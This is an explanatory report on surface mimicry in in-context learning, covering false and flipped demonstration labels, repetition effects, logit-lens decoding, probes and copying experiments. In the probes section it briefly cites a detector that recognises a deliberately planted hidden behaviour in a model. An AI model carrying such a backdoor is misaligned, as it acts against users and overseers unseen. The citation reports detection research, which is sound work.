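# Surface mimicry in in-context learning: telling imitated answers from known ones by how they are generated

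## Imitated and known answers: the basic ideas

A language model is a program that continues text. Given a few worked examples of a task and then a new case, it will usually answer the new case in the manner of the examples, without being retrained. Researchers call this in-context learning. The examples can indicate what the task is. They can also supply a form, a set of labels or a pattern of mistakes, which the model then reproduces without using any knowledge of the right answer. This report calls that second effect "surface mimicry", a descriptive phrase and not the name of a standard test. An imitated answer and a known one may be the same word, so the question is whether the model generates them differently.

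### Next-token prediction and demonstrations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next, written $p(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)$. To produce text, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Greedy decoding always picks the most likely token. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how often less likely tokens come up. The model's weights, the billions of numbers set during training, don't change while it generates text. The knowledge stored in them, such as the capital of a country, is called parametric knowledge.

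In-context learning adds nothing to this machinery. Someone places worked examples, called demonstrations, in front of a new question, and the model predicts the next token as it always does. Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, split each demonstration into four parts: a formatting marker for the input ($F_I$, for instance "Question:"), the input $x_k$, a marker for the output ($F_O$, for instance "Answer:") and the output $y_k$. With $K$ demonstrations and a new input $x$, the model computes

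$$P(y \mid F_I, x_1, F_O, y_1, \dots, F_I, x_K, F_O, y_K, F_I, x, F_O).$$

The markers recur in every demonstration while the inputs change, which helps explain why models pick up form so easily. Repetition strongly affects a model's predictions even when it carries no information. When Yan and colleagues repeated the sentence "Answer is A" in a prompt to LLaMA-7B, a small model from Meta, the probability of "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1. The same effect seems to have caused a mistake when LLaMA-65B had to say whether a sentence was positive. After demonstrations that repeated the pattern "Answer: True", it answered "True" for a sentence reporting that circulation revenue in Finland had decreased by 5%.

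### One prompt, four cases

A prompt might contain three question-and-answer pairs, all with wrong answers. The first question is which element has the chemical symbol H, and the answer given is "helium" instead of hydrogen. *Distinguishing Ignorance from Error in LLM Hallucinations* (Simhi, Herzig and colleagues, 2024) includes this pair in a set of deliberately false ones. The second question is which gas makes up most of the air, and the answer given is "oxygen" instead of nitrogen. The third is which element diamond consists of, and the answer given is "nitrogen" instead of carbon. The prompt ends with a fourth question, which element the French chemist Marguerite Perey discovered in 1939, and leaves the answer blank. The right answer is francium.

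Suppose the model has this fact in its weights and writes "francium". The format, a bare element name, comes from the demonstrations, and the answer itself comes from parametric knowledge.

Suppose instead that the model knows the correct element but writes "radium". Each demonstration names a plausible but false element, and the model has continued the pattern. Researchers call this an error despite knowledge, or HK+. In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) conjecture that false demonstrations work this way, with the model imitating the wrong answer even though it has the right one available.

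A model that doesn't know the fact might also write "radium". The demonstrations still show that the answer should be an element, and the model picks one associated with the question, because Perey worked at the Radium Institute in Paris. This is an error from ignorance, or HK−. The model can also guess correctly, since the question mentions a French chemist and francium is named after France.

In the fourth case, the model infers a rule from the demonstrations. Helium, oxygen and nitrogen each come one place after the right answer in the periodic table, so a model could infer the rule "name the next element". It would then go from francium, number 87, to number 88 and write "radium". This is correct by the rule of the prompt, and the model has learned something from the demonstrations instead of mimicking their surface.

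So three of the four cases can end in "radium", and "francium" may come from either knowledge or luck. The same problem arises in ordinary tests of in-context learning. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Copying to Composition* that in these tests, reusing a similar demonstration and working out the answer from the whole prompt lead to the same output, so a correct answer shows only that the context helped. They therefore built a task with made-up words in which copying and rule-following give different answers. About a third of their 17 models preferred the copied answer, and most of the others preferred the one that follows the rule.

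### When does a model know an answer?

To tell an error despite knowledge from an error out of ignorance, researchers need some independent verdict on what the model knows. The usual method is to ask the question repeatedly under a neutral prompt, one that contains no false examples and puts no pressure on the model. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, asked each question with ten different prompts, each holding four randomly chosen demonstrations, and took one greedy answer and sixteen sampled answers from every prompt. They sorted the results into four grades:

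| Grade | Greedy answers | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| HighlyKnown | always right | any | 24% |
| MaybeKnown | sometimes right | any | 23% |
| WeaklyKnown | never right | sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | never right | never right | 36% |

The shares are for PaLM 2-S, a Google model, on questions about people, places and works. Two questions in five fall in the middle grades. Asked for the capital of Toledo District in Belize, the model, using greedy decoding, answered "Belmopan" after some sets of demonstrations and "Punta Gorda", which is right, after others. The neutral prompt therefore still contains demonstrations, though harmless ones, and the choice among them can change whether the model is judged to know an answer. Simhi and colleagues keep only the questions the model gets right in all of a handful of attempts or in none, and set the rest aside.

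A "known answer" here is a correct answer that the model gives reliably under a neutral prompt. How many answers qualify depends on how strict the test is. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counts a fact as known only if, on each of four questions, the model is asked eight times and more than half of its gradable answers are correct. Two of the questions ask in one direction (what did Perey discover?) and two in the other (who discovered francium?), each in a different phrasing. The paper separately counts a fact as encoded if the model can supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of 2,150 facts, yet could not recall 25–33% of them without first writing out intermediate reasoning. "Ignorance" in an experiment therefore means that the model failed a recall test, though its weights may still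 encode the fact.

Earlier turns in a conversation also affect whether a model gives an answer it knows. In *Knowledge After Collapse*, Dutta, Patil and Bajaj (2026) used only questions that the model answered correctly in two wordings. They then contradicted the model until it adopted a false answer, and asked again. In 46 such cases, Llama 3.2 3B, another small Meta model, gave the right answer 16 times with the whole argument still in the prompt, and 42 times when the earlier conversation held only the original question and a neutral acknowledgement. The corresponding differences in the Qwen and DeepSeek models they tested were not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the size of the effect depends on the model. A model can also stop giving a known answer without any argument. Mistral-7B correctly placed the Java Trench in the Indian Ocean after three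 correct demonstrations, but placed it in the Pacific when Simhi and colleagues used a prompt that asked for factual answers and held one demonstration.

A consistent answer can also be misleading. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) compared questions by how often the thing asked about and the answer occur together in text. It reports that when this association was stronger, the model gave the same answer more consistently over ten runs and rated its own confidence higher, even when it was wrong. Checking answers against the truth rules out a consistent but wrong "radium", but not a consistent, correct "francium" that the model based on the word "French".

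### Across layers

If the output word doesn't show whether the answer was imitated or known, one can examine how the model produced it in two ways. The first is to follow the computation of a single token through the model's layers.

Nearly all current language models are transformers, stacks of some dozens of layers. At each token position and each layer the model holds a long list of numbers, the hidden state $h_\ell$. A layer does not replace this state; it adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the step, slightly simplified, as

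$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the state after the attention part has made its addition. The running sum is the residual stream. The attention part consists of several attention heads, each of which moves information from earlier positions to the current one. The other part, the MLP, transforms each position separately and often does the work of retrieving facts. Only attention moves information between positions, so whatever helium, oxygen and nitrogen contribute to the fourth answer has to arrive through attention heads.

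One kind of attention head seems suited to mimicry. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines an induction head by its behaviour on a repeated random sequence. The head attends to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and makes that token more probable ([A][B] … [A] → [B]). The mechanism takes two heads in different layers. The earlier head marks each token with the token before it, and the induction head uses these marks to find the token to copy. After the fourth "Answer:", such a head would favour "helium", "oxygen" and "nitrogen", which followed the earlier ones. Literal copying would not produce "radium". For that, the head would have to match by similarity, a looser version that Olsson and colleagues also propose.

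They suggested that induction heads might account for most in-context learning in large models, but their evidence at that scale was mainly correlational. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, instead measured accuracy on tasks with demonstrations, and disabled heads in 12 models. Accuracy depended mostly on another type, function-vector heads, which carry a compact representation of the task. When Yin and Steinhardt spared the heads that served as both types, disabling induction heads in models above a billion parameters reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) confirms that function-vector heads matter more than induction heads in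 three further models, although two of them relied more on induction heads than the third did. Copying a token and representing a task therefore depend at least partly on different components, which is a reason to expect different traces. The two types of head are not fully separate, since some function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

The logit lens is a way to read the hidden state midway. After the last layer $L$, the model normalises the state and multiplies it by a matrix $W_U$ to get one score, or logit, per token in the vocabulary; the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same final step to an earlier layer $\ell$:

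$$p_\ell(t_{n+1} \mid t_1, \dots, t_n) = \mathrm{softmax}\big(W_U \cdot \mathrm{LayerNorm}(h_\ell^{(n)})\big).$$

Halawi and colleagues used it to locate the critical layers, where predictions under correct and false demonstrations begin to diverge sharply. In the running example, a trace with "francium" ahead in the middle layers and "radium" ahead at the end would be evidence against ignorance. It would not be conclusive, because a model that applies the next-element rule might well produce francium as an intermediate step toward radium, so the second and fourth cases could produce similar traces.

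A clear internal commitment to an answer doesn't prove that the model knows it, either. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) asked four models 2,256 factual questions, without false demonstrations, and averaged the hidden states of all questions that received the same answer. For a new question, one can then check whether the hidden state is closest to the average for the answer the model goes on to give. In Llama-3.1-8B, this was true for 32% of questions at layer 14 and 71% at layer 15. The states matched the model's own answer whether or not it was correct.

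### Across tokens

The second direction runs along the text. Each new token comes with a fresh probability distribution, and its entropy says how widely the prediction is spread over the vocabulary $V$:

$$H_n = -\sum_{v \in V} p(v \mid t_1, \dots, t_n)\,\log_2 p(v \mid t_1, \dots, t_n).$$

If "francium" and "radium" each have probability one half, the entropy is 1 bit. At 0.9 and 0.1 it is about 0.47 bits, and at certainty it is zero. Where the entropy is measured matters as much as its value. If a model writes "francium" in several pieces, most of the choice may lie in the first piece, with the rest nearly certain however the model arrived at the first. Low entropy also has more than one cause. The repeated "Answer is A" made the model nearly certain with no fact behind the answer. The two directions can also be combined by computing the entropy of the logit-lens prediction at every layer.

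### Probes and AUROC

A probe tests a hidden state for a property the researcher has chosen, such as whether the answer is correct, whereas the logit lens reads off words. It is a simple classifier, typically a weighted sum $s = w \cdot h + b$ of the numbers in the hidden state, with weights fitted on labelled examples. A successful probe shows that the state contains the information. Barez and colleagues stress that this does not show that the model uses the information, and that a failed probe does not show that the information is missing.

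The usual score for a probe or any other detector is the AUROC, the chance that a random positive case gets a higher value than a random negative one:

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = P(s_{\text{positive}} > s_{\text{negative}}).$$

A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that separates the cases perfectly scores 1. Barez and colleagues cite a detector that scored above 0.99 at recognising when a deliberately planted hidden behaviour was active in a model. Errors on facts that the model knows are much harder to detect. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) tested six detectors, based on internal states or on uncertainty, on questions that draw on facts Llama-3.1-8B could state separately. The detectors scored between 0.52 and 0.73.

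Rana's results are closer to the contrast between the second and third cases. He separated wrong answers where the model could still pick the right option in multiple choice from those where it could not. In Llama-3.1-8B, the closeness of the hidden state to the right answer's average reached 0.77, the right answer's rank in the final output 0.82, and the model's confidence in its own reply 0.66. Only the confidence score can be computed without knowing the right answer.

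### From a trace to a cause

The subject depends on two claims: processes that produce similar text may still leave different traces, and the difference may reveal which process produced a given text. The first claim is modest, and the findings on attention heads give it some support. Inferring the cause from a difference in traces is riskier.

Traces differ for many reasons. A question about Perey is rarer and harder than one about hydrogen, and difficulty alone may raise entropy or delay the layer at which an answer emerges. Length may also play a part. According to *The Illusion of Progress* (2025), wrong answers tend to be longer, and measuring length alone often detects them as well as more elaborate methods do, or better. Format can matter too. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) reports that a well-known probe for truth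 fell to chance when researchers negated the test sentences. Experiments that keep the question fixed and change only the demonstrations avoid much of this problem. It is harder to avoid in studies that collect right and wrong answers to different questions, and many of the detectors above come from such studies.

The other difficulty is that imitation and knowledge can both contribute to one answer. *Is In-Context Learning Learning?* (de Wynter, 2025) describes the model's working state as a combination of the prompt and what the frozen weights already hold. Even the imitated "radium" may need some knowledge of chemistry, because the model has to find an element that is wrong in the same plausible way as the others. Yan and colleagues describe the demonstrations as creating many connections between tokens, some of which agree and some compete. In the made-up-word task of Yang and colleagues,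 three of the 17 models gave similar probabilities to the copied answer and the rule-following answer. A method that must label every answer as either imitated or known cannot describe such models accurately.

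## Experiments in which copying and solving give different answers

Researchers separate copying from solving by writing prompts in which the two lead to different answers. A prompt might contain simple sums whose answers are 1, 2 and 3, and then ask for 68 − 60. The model writes 4 if it continues the series and 8 if it subtracts. With a few hundred such prompts, researchers can count how often the model gives each answer, or compare the probabilities it assigns to them.

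Such a count shows how often models imitated, but not whether a model that wrote 4 had also worked out 8. The count also depends on which answer the researchers label as imitated, and for some prompts that label is disputable.

### Random and flipped labels

An early result suggested that the answers in demonstrations hardly matter. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the labels in the demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models, with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions, normally with 16 demonstrations per prompt. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points. In a smaller test with two models and two types of task, demonstrations with only wrong labels preserved 92–100% of the benefit of demonstrations in three of the four model-task combinations. In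 the fourth, performance fell by nearly 10%.

Other changes lowered performance more. It fell by 3–16 points in most set-ups when Min and colleagues took the input sentences from an unrelated collection of text. It fell by 5–16 points when they used random English words as labels and had the model predict the label directly. The model seems to use the demonstrations to identify the possible labels, the kind of text to expect and the answer format, and to rely mostly on its weights to link a text to its label.

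Random labels don't quite set copying against solving, because with two possible labels about half of the random ones are still right, and together they favor no particular answer. Flipped labels do create a conflict. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) swapped the labels in the demonstrations, so that every positive review was labeled "negative" and every negative review "positive", but scored the test answers against the normal labels. A model that ignores the swap keeps its accuracy, while one that is right 80% of the time with normal labels and follows the swap perfectly drops to 20%, well below the 50% expected from guessing.

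With flipped labels, the average accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 across the datasets fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. Small models hardly changed their answers, and the original GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing. Instruction tuning (further training on tasks phrased as instructions) also weakened the effect. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31%, while their instruction-tuned versions did not fall below guessing. Flipped labels can affect a model's predictions even when its answers don't reverse. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (2023) reports that models which beat guessing with normal labels usually perform significantly worse with flipped ones, and that the entropy of their predictions also differs.

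It is hard to say whether a model that follows flipped labels is imitating or learning. Its answers are false by the ordinary meaning of the words, so they could count as imitated errors, but text-davinci-002 had to tell the two classes apart to give the reversed label 77.5% of the time. Accuracy far below chance is therefore a sign that the model has the relevant information. It may have taken some of that information from the demonstrations, because large models in the same experiments could also learn an abstract numerical classification where prior knowledge doesn't help.

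Researchers have scored the same behaviour in opposite ways. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, count following flipped labels as "intelligence" and keeping the usual label as the behaviour of a "parrot". Halawi and colleagues, who decoded the layers of models shown permuted labels, treat agreement with the wrong label as imitation. Both choices are defensible, but readers can't compare rates of imitation between papers without checking what each one counted.

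### Inferring an answer, then naming it

A model might handle odd labels by solving the task first and choosing the word afterwards. Tao, Chen and Liu (2024) propose in *Inference and Verbalization Functions During In-Context Learning* that earlier layers infer an answer in a form that doesn't depend on the label words, and later layers translate it into whatever labels the demonstrations use.

To test this, they used pairs of prompts that asked whether one sentence follows from another. The demonstrations in the first prompt were labelled "true" and "false", while those in the second used "cat" for true and "dog" for false. The two prompts ended with different test questions, and they picked pairs in which the model gave opposite answers, such as "true" to the first and "dog" to the second. They then copied the hidden state at the last token of the first run, at one layer, into the same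 place in the second run. If this state holds the answer but not yet the word for it, the second run should output "cat", which neither run had produced before.

In Gemma-7B, an open model from Google, this happened most often when Tao and colleagues swapped the states around layers 18 to 20. They found similar transitions in three other models with up to 70 billion parameters, and in sentiment and topic classification. They generally kept only settings in which the model was right more than 70% of the time, so the evidence is about models that use the new labels accurately.

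In these prompts, the word "cat" comes from the demonstrations and the choice of "cat" over "dog" comes from solving the task. Counting copied labels would therefore make every answer look imitated. To detect imitation in the choice itself, researchers need demonstrations that favour one label for a reason unrelated to the question.

### How repetition favours an answer

Repetition can supply such a reason. Yan and colleagues, who raised the probability of "A" by repeating "Answer is A", also measured how the effect grows in general. Let $s = (w_1, \dots, w_L)$ be a sentence that already appears $N$ times in the prompt. They averaged the probabilities of its tokens when the model reads it once more:

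$$\mathrm{TP}_N = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} p\big(w_i \mid \underbrace{s, \dots, s}_{N\ \text{times}}, w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}\big).$$

This average rises with $N$, even if the sentence is a string of random tokens.

Real demonstrations repeat only some of their parts, so Yan and colleagues kept a few positions fixed and filled the others with new random tokens in every copy. Two fixed tokens were enough to produce the effect. When the two were adjacent, the probability of the second after the first rose from 0 to about 0.4 within several repetitions. When other tokens separated them, it rose to about 0.2, and the distance made little difference. They call this token co-occurrence reinforcement and found it stronger in larger models.

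A likely cause is that ordinary text repeats itself. In the English Wikipedia, they estimated

$$P_n = p\big(w_i = w \mid w \text{ occurs } n \text{ times in } w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}\big),$$

averaged over the vocabulary. The more often a word has occurred in a passage, the more likely it is to come next, so a model trained to predict text benefits from learning this regularity. The evidence is a match between two trends. They did not train a model on text without the regularity to see whether the effect disappears.

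Reinforcement is often useful; for example, it can teach a model what form its answer should take. On MMLU, a collection of multiple-choice exam questions, LLaMA-65B learned from the demonstrations to answer with one of the letters A to D. It still did so when Yan and colleagues masked the questions and the text of the options in the demonstrations. When they instead replaced the option letters or the marker "Answer:", the probability of answering with a letter fell sharply. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the demonstrations taught the model to begin its answers with "Let's think step by step". Most of the increase in the phrase's probability vanished when they masked the line break that always preceded it.

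The same mechanism can favour a wrong answer. One experiment added an empty phrase such as "Looking forward to your choice" to the demonstrations whose answer was D and to every test question. With two demonstrations, accuracy on questions whose answer was D rose from 60.0% with ordinary demonstrations to 64.1%, while accuracy on the other questions fell from 64.6% to 62.6%.

In a second experiment, they rearranged the options so that the right answer in every demonstration was D. All the demonstrations were still correct. The table gives the accuracy with five demonstrations. The last column follows from each letter being the right answer to the same number of test questions.

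| Demonstrations | Right answer is D | Right answer is A, B or C | All questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.3% | 63.4% | 60.6% |
| Answers balanced | 59.5% | 64.4% | 63.2% |
| Answer always D | 77.2% | 58.1% | 62.8% |

Overall accuracy is nearly the same in the last two rows because the model gained about as many right answers on D questions as it lost elsewhere. Someone who looked only at the total would miss the imitation. Some of the extra right answers are also imitated, since the model chose D because it was frequent, and D happened to be correct.

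### One conflict prompt from start to finish

In Yang and colleagues' task with made-up words, the model has to copy from a similar demonstration or combine two rules. One prompt describes a small invented language and gives two words for each of the following requests, in mixed order. It ends with a new word, "glev", whose form the model has to supply.

| Request | Forms in the prompt |
|---|---|
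| one | glon-lu, fooz-lu |
| many | pliv-dor, bouz-dor |
| small | berb-ek, plaind-ek |
| big | stoosh-an, crood-an |
| small one | kraix-ek-lu, plut-ek-lu |
| big one | lask-an-lu, twix-an-lu |
| big many | swoov-an-dor, doot-an-dor |
| **small many** | **glev-?** |

The single requests show that -ek means small and -dor means many, and the double requests show that the size ending comes first. Following these rules gives "glev-ek-dor". The prompt never shows "small many", and the most similar demonstrations are for "small one". Copying their endings gives "glev-ek-lu", which differs from the rule-based answer only in the last ending.

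The score compares the probabilities of the whole words. If $p_r$ is the probability of the form that follows the rules and $p_c$ that of the copied form, then

$$m = \log p_r - \log p_c, \qquad P(\text{copy}) = \frac{p_c}{p_c + p_r} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

For Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, the average margin $m$ over many such prompts was −2.1. On a prompt with this margin, the copied form is about eight times as probable as the correct one, and $P(\text{copy})$ is 0.89. For Qwen3-8B, a newer model from Alibaba, the average was +8.9. On a prompt with that margin, the correct form is about 7,000 times as probable as the copied one.

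$P(\text{copy})$ compares only the copied and correct answers. When the models generated text freely, Pythia-2.8B gave the copied form for 36% of the prompts and the correct one for 5%. For another 42%, it added a single ending and stopped. OLMo-2-1B had a $P(\text{copy})$ of 0.58, but it wrote the copied form for only 3% of prompts and the correct form for 1%, and nearly always left the word incomplete. A high $P(\text{copy})$ therefore means that the model is more likely to give the copied answer than the correct one, but the actual rate of copying can be much lower than the score.

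To check that the similar demonstration was responsible, Yang and colleagues also blocked the model's attention to particular words as it produced the answer. Blocking the -lu in the "small one" lines moved Pythia's margin from −2.1 to +2.6, in favour of the correct form. Blocking the word "many" in the final request moved Qwen's margin from +8.9 to −1.5. Blocking unrelated lines had almost no effect. These results are stronger evidence of copying than the answers alone, because they connect the preference to a specific ending in the prompt.

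Even so, a model that copies may not be able to produce a better answer. In a further test, the researchers altered the hidden state at the requested word to match the one from a prompt with the opposite request. All the models then shifted towards the form that fit the new request if the prompt had already shown that form. If it had not, the Pythia models rarely produced it. They apparently detected the request but couldn't build the new form. The words and endings also change from prompt to prompt, so no model has the answer stored in its weights. The task therefore separates copying from following a rule, but it doesn't test whether a model suppresses a fact it knows.

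A related test separates matching from indiscriminate copying. Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrast Matters*, put a paraphrase of the test input among the demonstrations and shuffled the labels. A model that copies from the most similar input repeats the label now attached to the paraphrase, while one that copies indiscriminately may repeat any other label. Models they had fine-tuned on prompts full of similar examples were somewhat more likely to copy regardless of similarity.

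### Copying and solving during pretraining

Some developers publish checkpoints, copies of a model's weights saved at intervals during training, which let researchers see when copying gives way to solving. Yang and colleagues found that OLMo-2-7B could usually produce combinations shown in the prompt after about 224 billion tokens of training text. Between 336 and 630 billion tokens, the requested value began to affect the margin more than the ending of the closest demonstration did. Accuracy on the missing combination rose above chance only at about 1.5 trillion tokens, and the model began to write the form without being given candidates at about 3.6 trillion. Accuracy alone would therefore have shown no progress for most of a trillion tokens after the requested value had become the stronger influence.

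This suggests that models eventually stop copying, but Wen and colleagues found a less orderly pattern. They tested OLMo 3 and Apertus, two open model families, throughout pretraining with several kinds of conflict prompt. One was the arithmetic series described above, with 32 demonstrations and 494 test questions. OLMo 3 32B subtracted correctly in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens of training, 0% after 2.19 trillion, and 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. In other prompts, all the demonstrations had the same answer. For example, a model counting the letter "r" might see several words that each contain two, then a word that contains none. On this test, the smaller OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout training.

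Wen and colleagues checked several ways in which the swing from 81% to 0% and back could be an artefact. The models' accuracy on ten common datasets, including mathematics problems, was stable over the same period, so their general ability was not fluctuating. The swings also appeared when the researchers compared the probabilities of the two answers instead of counting correct ones, which rules out a small shift across a threshold as the cause. One additional training step left the probabilities almost unchanged. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints reduced the swings but didn't remove them.

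They suggest that circuits for pattern-matching and for solving compete for limited capacity, and that recent training text determines which prevail. They support this with a small experiment on one kind of prompt. When they continued training a checkpoint on text selected to favour one or the other, its behaviour on the arithmetic series settled in the intended direction. The model also doesn't switch between copying and solving on all tasks at once. Across checkpoints, the correlation between results for flipped labels on two sets of film reviews was only 0.43, and between sentiment and topic classification it was near zero.

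Of the experiments based only on answers, this one comes closest to showing errors despite knowledge. A model that solves the subtraction problems, fails all of them 20 billion tokens later and then solves them again has probably not forgotten how to subtract. But the evidence that the ability is stable comes from other datasets. Showing that a particular wrong answer was an error despite knowledge would require giving the same checkpoint the same problem under a neutral prompt.

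### Copied fragments and repeated attempts

Demonstrations for mathematics problems often include the steps of the solution, and a model can copy a number from those steps into its answer to a new problem. Yan, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Take Things Out of Context*, describe a case with Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The question concerns six jars of sprinkles, each enough for 8 cupcakes, and pans that hold 12 cupcakes. The correct answer is 4 pans. When the demonstration was about jars that each hold 160 quarters, the model copied the 160, which appears nowhere in the question. It multiplied 6 by 160, then divided by 8 and by 12 to get 10 pans. With a different demonstration, about the price of a bicycle, it gave the right answer.

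Copying is usually not visible in a wrong answer. Yan, Shen and colleagues examined 180 wrong answers from cases in which the choice of demonstration had affected the result. Only 17 contained information from the demonstration. The others were calculation errors (41), errors in the reasoning steps (57) and repetitive output (65). The researchers then used attention weights and gradients to estimate which tokens had influenced each answer, and attributed about 60% of the errors to distraction by the demonstration. The 17 visible cases are a lower limit on the demonstration's influence, and how far the true figure exceeds that limit depends on how reliable the estimate is. Because the sample was chosen for its sensitivity to demonstrations, the 60% figure does not apply to mathematical errors in general.

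Something similar happens when a model's prompt contains its own earlier attempts. Many AI agents, models that act in several steps towards a goal, keep their past attempts (trajectories) in the prompt, each with a score (reward). An agent that learns from the rewards should repeat good attempts and avoid bad ones, while one that imitates should repeat attempts whatever their reward. Kwon, Koh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* with Qwen-3.5-9B on programming problems, where each attempt is one program. They placed ten earlier attempts in the prompt, generated 500 new programs for each condition, and counted how many had the same structure as one of the ten.

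When the prompt did not include the attempts, 16.3% of the new programs still matched one of them, because the same model had written them all. When the prompt included the attempts but no rewards, 34.3% matched. The difference of 18 percentage points measures imitation. Without the first figure, one would have wrongly attributed almost half of the 34.3% to imitation. The same caution applies to any count of copied answers, since a model may produce the "copied" answer without having seen it.

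Rewards changed little:

| Content of the prompt | Programs that match an earlier attempt |
|---|---|
| Problem only | 16.3% |
| Attempts without rewards | 34.3% |
| Attempts with true rewards | 30.5% |
| Attempts all marked as failures | about 27% |
| True rewards and an instruction not to imitate the failures | about 30% |
| Attempts at a different problem | about 13% |

With true rewards, the model repeated the best attempt more often (3.0% of programs instead of 1.8%) and the worst one less often (2.5% instead of 3.1%), as expected. But it still repeated the worst attempt far more often than it did without any record (0.7%). Position had a larger effect. When Kwon and colleagues moved the best attempt to the end of the prompt, the model repeated it in 13.2% of programs. Moving the worst attempt there barely changed how often the model repeated it, so copying depended partly on an attempt's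 quality.

The replay figures come from a single model of moderate size. The same authors tested six models, including GPT-5-mini, on the related question of whether rewards help agents improve. The models did better with earlier attempts in the prompt in 147 of the 360 model-problem pairs. True rewards gave a better result than both random and flipped rewards in only 14 of those 147.

### Answers that are neither copied nor solved

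All these counts require the imitated answer to be known in advance, as a label, a number or an earlier program. But some wrong answers come from the prompt even though they don't appear in it. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) placed an irrelevant statement before a factual question. In one prompt, the statement is that Honda produces the Honda Civic, and the question is what the original language of the film *A Secret* is. Llama-3 answers "French" without the statement and "Japanese" with it.

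Cheng and colleagues propose that the model produces "Japanese" by combining the category that the question calls for, here a language, with a feature of the context, here the country of the car maker. The model neither copied this answer nor solved the task. The imitated "radium" of the earlier example could have a similar origin, with one part of the prompt fixing the category and another part fixing the choice within it. This experiment is only indirect evidence about demonstrations, though, because the added text was an unrelated statement and not a worked example of the same task.

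They combined 27,600 questions with up to 3,900 statements each, for a total of 106 million prompts. The irrelevant statement changed Llama-3's answer in 38.3% of cases and Mistral's in 48.0%. Accuracy fell much less, from 47.2% to 43.1% for Llama-3, because many answers were already wrong and some changed from wrong to right. The model can reach a right answer this way if the context happens to suggest the correct language.

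To find out how many of the new answers were blends, the researchers selected answers that were among the model's three most probable with the statement but not among its ten most probable without it. Of 500 such answers, 84.4% belonged to the right category, 81.6% used a recognisable feature of the statement, and 71.0% did both. The last figure applies only to these selected answers, some of which were the model's second or third choice. It also depends on human judgement of what counts as a feature of a car or a composer, and an inventive annotator can find many connections. In a statistical test on separate samples, particular statements went with particular answers far more often than chance would predict, which supports the link.

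The same lists show that in about a quarter of the prompts, Llama-3's first choice was an answer that the context had introduced. In roughly 60% of those, at least one answer that the model also favoured without the context was still among the top three. If the model writes "Japanese", a plain count of answers doesn't show whether "French" came a close second or had dropped off the list. The surviving alternative is not always correct, since Llama-3 answered fewer than half of the questions correctly even without the irrelevant statement.

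## Decoding each layer when the examples are wrong

A model that answers wrongly after false demonstrations may have favoured the right answer in an earlier layer. Researchers check this by putting the same kind of test question after correct demonstrations and after false ones, using the logit lens to decode both runs layer by layer, and looking for the layer at which the predictions diverge. Halawi and colleagues introduced this comparison in 2023 and published it at ICLR in 2024. They conjectured that the model still has the right answer available, since models often do well on such tasks without any demonstrations.

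### Fourteen tasks with permuted labels

All 14 datasets were text classification tasks, covering sentiment, hate speech, paraphrase, topic, and whether one sentence follows from another. The wrong labels followed a fixed rule. In a news task with four classes, for example, all world news might be labeled "Sports", all sports news "Business", all business news "Science", and all science news "World". The input $x_i$ has the label $y_i = \sigma(\mathrm{class}(x_i))$, where $\sigma$ is a cyclic permutation of the classes. With two classes, this flips the labels.

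Halawi and colleagues tested 11 models with 410 million to 20 billion parameters: GPT2-XL, GPT-J, GPT-NeoX, instruction-tuned versions of these three, four Pythia models and Llama 2 7B. With 40 demonstrations, GPT-J's accuracy was 28 points lower after permuted labels than after correct ones. The gap was 15 points when the labels were random and 12 when half were correct. Confusion alone does not explain the drop with permuted labels, because on tasks with more than two labels, GPT-J chose the particular wrong label that the permutation assigned about twice as often after 40 demonstrations as at the start.

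These figures are calibrated accuracies. Models often favor one label whatever the input. A model that gives "True" a probability of about 0.7 for most pairs of sentences will answer "True" almost every time, so comparing the labels' probabilities directly would mostly measure this bias. With two labels, calibrated accuracy instead compares the right label's probability with that label's median over the dataset. If the median for "True" is 0.7, a pair whose right label is "True" counts as correct at 0.75 and as wrong at 0.65. With $k$ labels, the threshold is the $\frac{k-1}{k}$ quantile and guessing scores $1/k$. With four labels, for example, the right label's probability has to be in the top quarter of that label's probabilities over the dataset.

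The correction matters most at intermediate layers, where uncalibrated accuracies are noisier and sometimes no better than guessing. After the correction, a correct score means only that the model's hidden state leans towards the right label more than it does for most other inputs. The model might still have written a different label if it had stopped at that layer.

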